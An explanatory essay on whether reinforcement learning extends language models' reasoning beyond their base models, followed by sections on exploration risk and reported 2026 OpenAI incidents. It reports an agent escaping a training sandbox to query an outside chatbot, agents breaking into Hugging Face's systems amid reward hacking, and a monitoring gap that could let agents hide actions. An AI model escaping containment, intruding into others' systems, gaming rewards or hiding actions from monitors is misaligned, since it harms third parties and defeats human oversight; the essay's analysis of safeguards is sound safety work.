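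The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, so its pass@100 is 99.4%, while the trained model's is 50%.

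A model with many attempts might also reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had answered 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it gave at least one valid line of reasoning. The researchers conclude that current training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems they can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, did add new ways of reasoning.

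The loss at high k may come partly from falling entropy, since a model that keeps writing the same solution gains little from extra attempts. On all five mathematics benchmarks in Jin and colleagues' experiments, pass@64 tended to be higher when entropy was higher, though on one the link was very weak. If so, training that preserves entropy should reduce the loss.

Other researchers dispute the conclusion itself. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported that, after much longer training on more varied tasks, their model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of problems during training, can also take a model beyond what its base model can do. A plausible reason is that easier problems prepare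 the model for harder ones. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of solving a hard one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success rises from 0.8% to 34%.

Yue and colleagues' largest model had 32 billion parameters, and later models have produced more impressive results. The Indian Express article *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* describes a general-purpose model that, according to OpenAI, disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which had been open for decades. That result doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how many attempts the base model would have needed to find the same argument.

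A base model can in principle produce any text, since softmax gives every token some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even uniformly random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. The dispute is therefore about what a model can find in a feasible number of attempts.

In 2025, Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi proved a minimum computing time for a learner that can use the base model only by drawing samples from it. The minimum depends on the base model's coverage of good responses, and it applies even when the learner needs little reward feedback. For instance, if the base model gives a good response once in a million attempts, the learner should expect to draw about a million samples.

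Under further assumptions, a learner that explores one step at a time can do much better, because the base model then has to give enough probability only to each good token, not to the whole response. Similarly, random actions extremely rarely complete the 20-step chain, but each step is correct about half the time. The theorems apply to a simplified type of model, so they show why the base model matters but can't be used to predict where training of a real model will stop.

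### Coherent exploration can do more harm than random action

An agent that can run programs and send messages may do damage while it is still learning, because each attempt consists of real actions, whereas a failed attempt at a proof does no damage.

AI safety researchers have long worried that an agent exploring with one consistent plan could do more harm than one taking isolated random actions. Suppose a robot can move in four directions, and the receiver for its stop button is ten squares away in a straight line. If the robot chooses every move at random, its chance of going straight there is about one in a million. If it instead makes a single random decision to explore in that direction and then follows a plan, it arrives in ten moves. Directed exploration solves the 20-step chain quickly for the same reason.

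Language models explore coherently even though they sample tokens at random, one at a time. Suppose an agent's first approach to a task fails and the agent happens to sample the word "instead". The tokens that follow will usually describe a sensible alternative, and the agent may spend hours carrying it out. The randomness affects which plan the agent follows, but a capable model still carries out most of the steps competently.

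A capable model may also recognise danger in advance. An ε-greedy robot that knows door D is a trap still sometimes opens it at random, whereas a language model can give such an action a very low probability. But training involves many attempts, and an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of doing something harmful on each attempt will do so about ten times in ten million.

### The training incident of September 2026

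On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training environment that was supposed to block access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*, the agent got through a gap in the restrictions and sent at least 20 queries to another organisation's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and someone stopped it by hand more than two hours later.

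OpenAI then paused tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models, and said it would never resume training the model involved. The pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, with internet access barred. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the environment, and fixed previously unknown flaws that they found.

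In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models only without live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Without internet access, the agent still samples its actions at random, but some of the dangerous ones no longer have any effect.

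### Was exploration to blame?

The clearest cause of the September incident was weak containment, since the restrictions had a gap and the automatic stop failed. *Reward hacking*, in which an agent earns reward by a shortcut that its designers did not intend, is a less obvious explanation because OpenAI reported that the reward signal already penalised this behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent's question about France looks like a test of whether the connection worked, which would be exploration in the everyday sense, but that is a guess.

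Reward hacking is more prominent in accounts of an earlier incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop, and incomplete safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full hacking abilities. The break-in happened during evaluations, so the agents were exploring within a task, and the random sampling developers use to collect training data was not the immediate cause. The Indian Express reports that in the same month OpenAI traced another model's unwanted actions to its persistence on long tasks.

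Exploration and reward hacking are connected, though, because sampling can find a shortcut that the reward then reinforces. Suppose one attempt in a million contains a shortcut that the grader accepts. On a hard problem, the other seven attempts in the group may all fail, and the shortcut's reward is then 0.875 above the group average. Training makes the shortcut more likely, so it appears more often and is reinforced again. If the grader rejects the shortcut, training doesn't reinforce it in this way.

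Sampling less widely would therefore be an unreliable safeguard. It might keep the agent from finding some shortcuts, but it would also keep it from finding some legitimate solutions. Once training has reinforced a shortcut, a model whose output distribution has almost no entropy will take it nearly every time.

A developer could measure how much exploration contributes to escape attempts by running the same training, with the same rewards, in a sealed environment at several sampling temperatures and counting the attempts at each. Without such a comparison, the claim that exploration caused the incidents is conjecture, and OpenAI names causes of a different kind. Sampling on this scale does require stricter containment, which has to withstand the most unusual of millions of attempts as well as the typical one.

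OpenAI's proposed safeguards deal with rewards and containment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which came out on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures:

- check training tasks for exploitable flaws, and penalise attempts to exploit them;
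- hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to conceal its intentions;
- test the containment repeatedly with models from the training run itself;
- monitor agents live, with a system that pauses a run automatically before it does harm;
- store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

None of these measures makes the model's sampling less random. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that adopting all of them would greatly improve on present practice but might not be enough.

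The containment tests use exploration deliberately. Saunders and colleagues found that a game-playing agent's random exploration in effect searched for their Blocker's mistakes. OpenAI now has its strongest models search for gaps in its own defences, though such a search can miss some. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of 22 October they had not verified the fixes.
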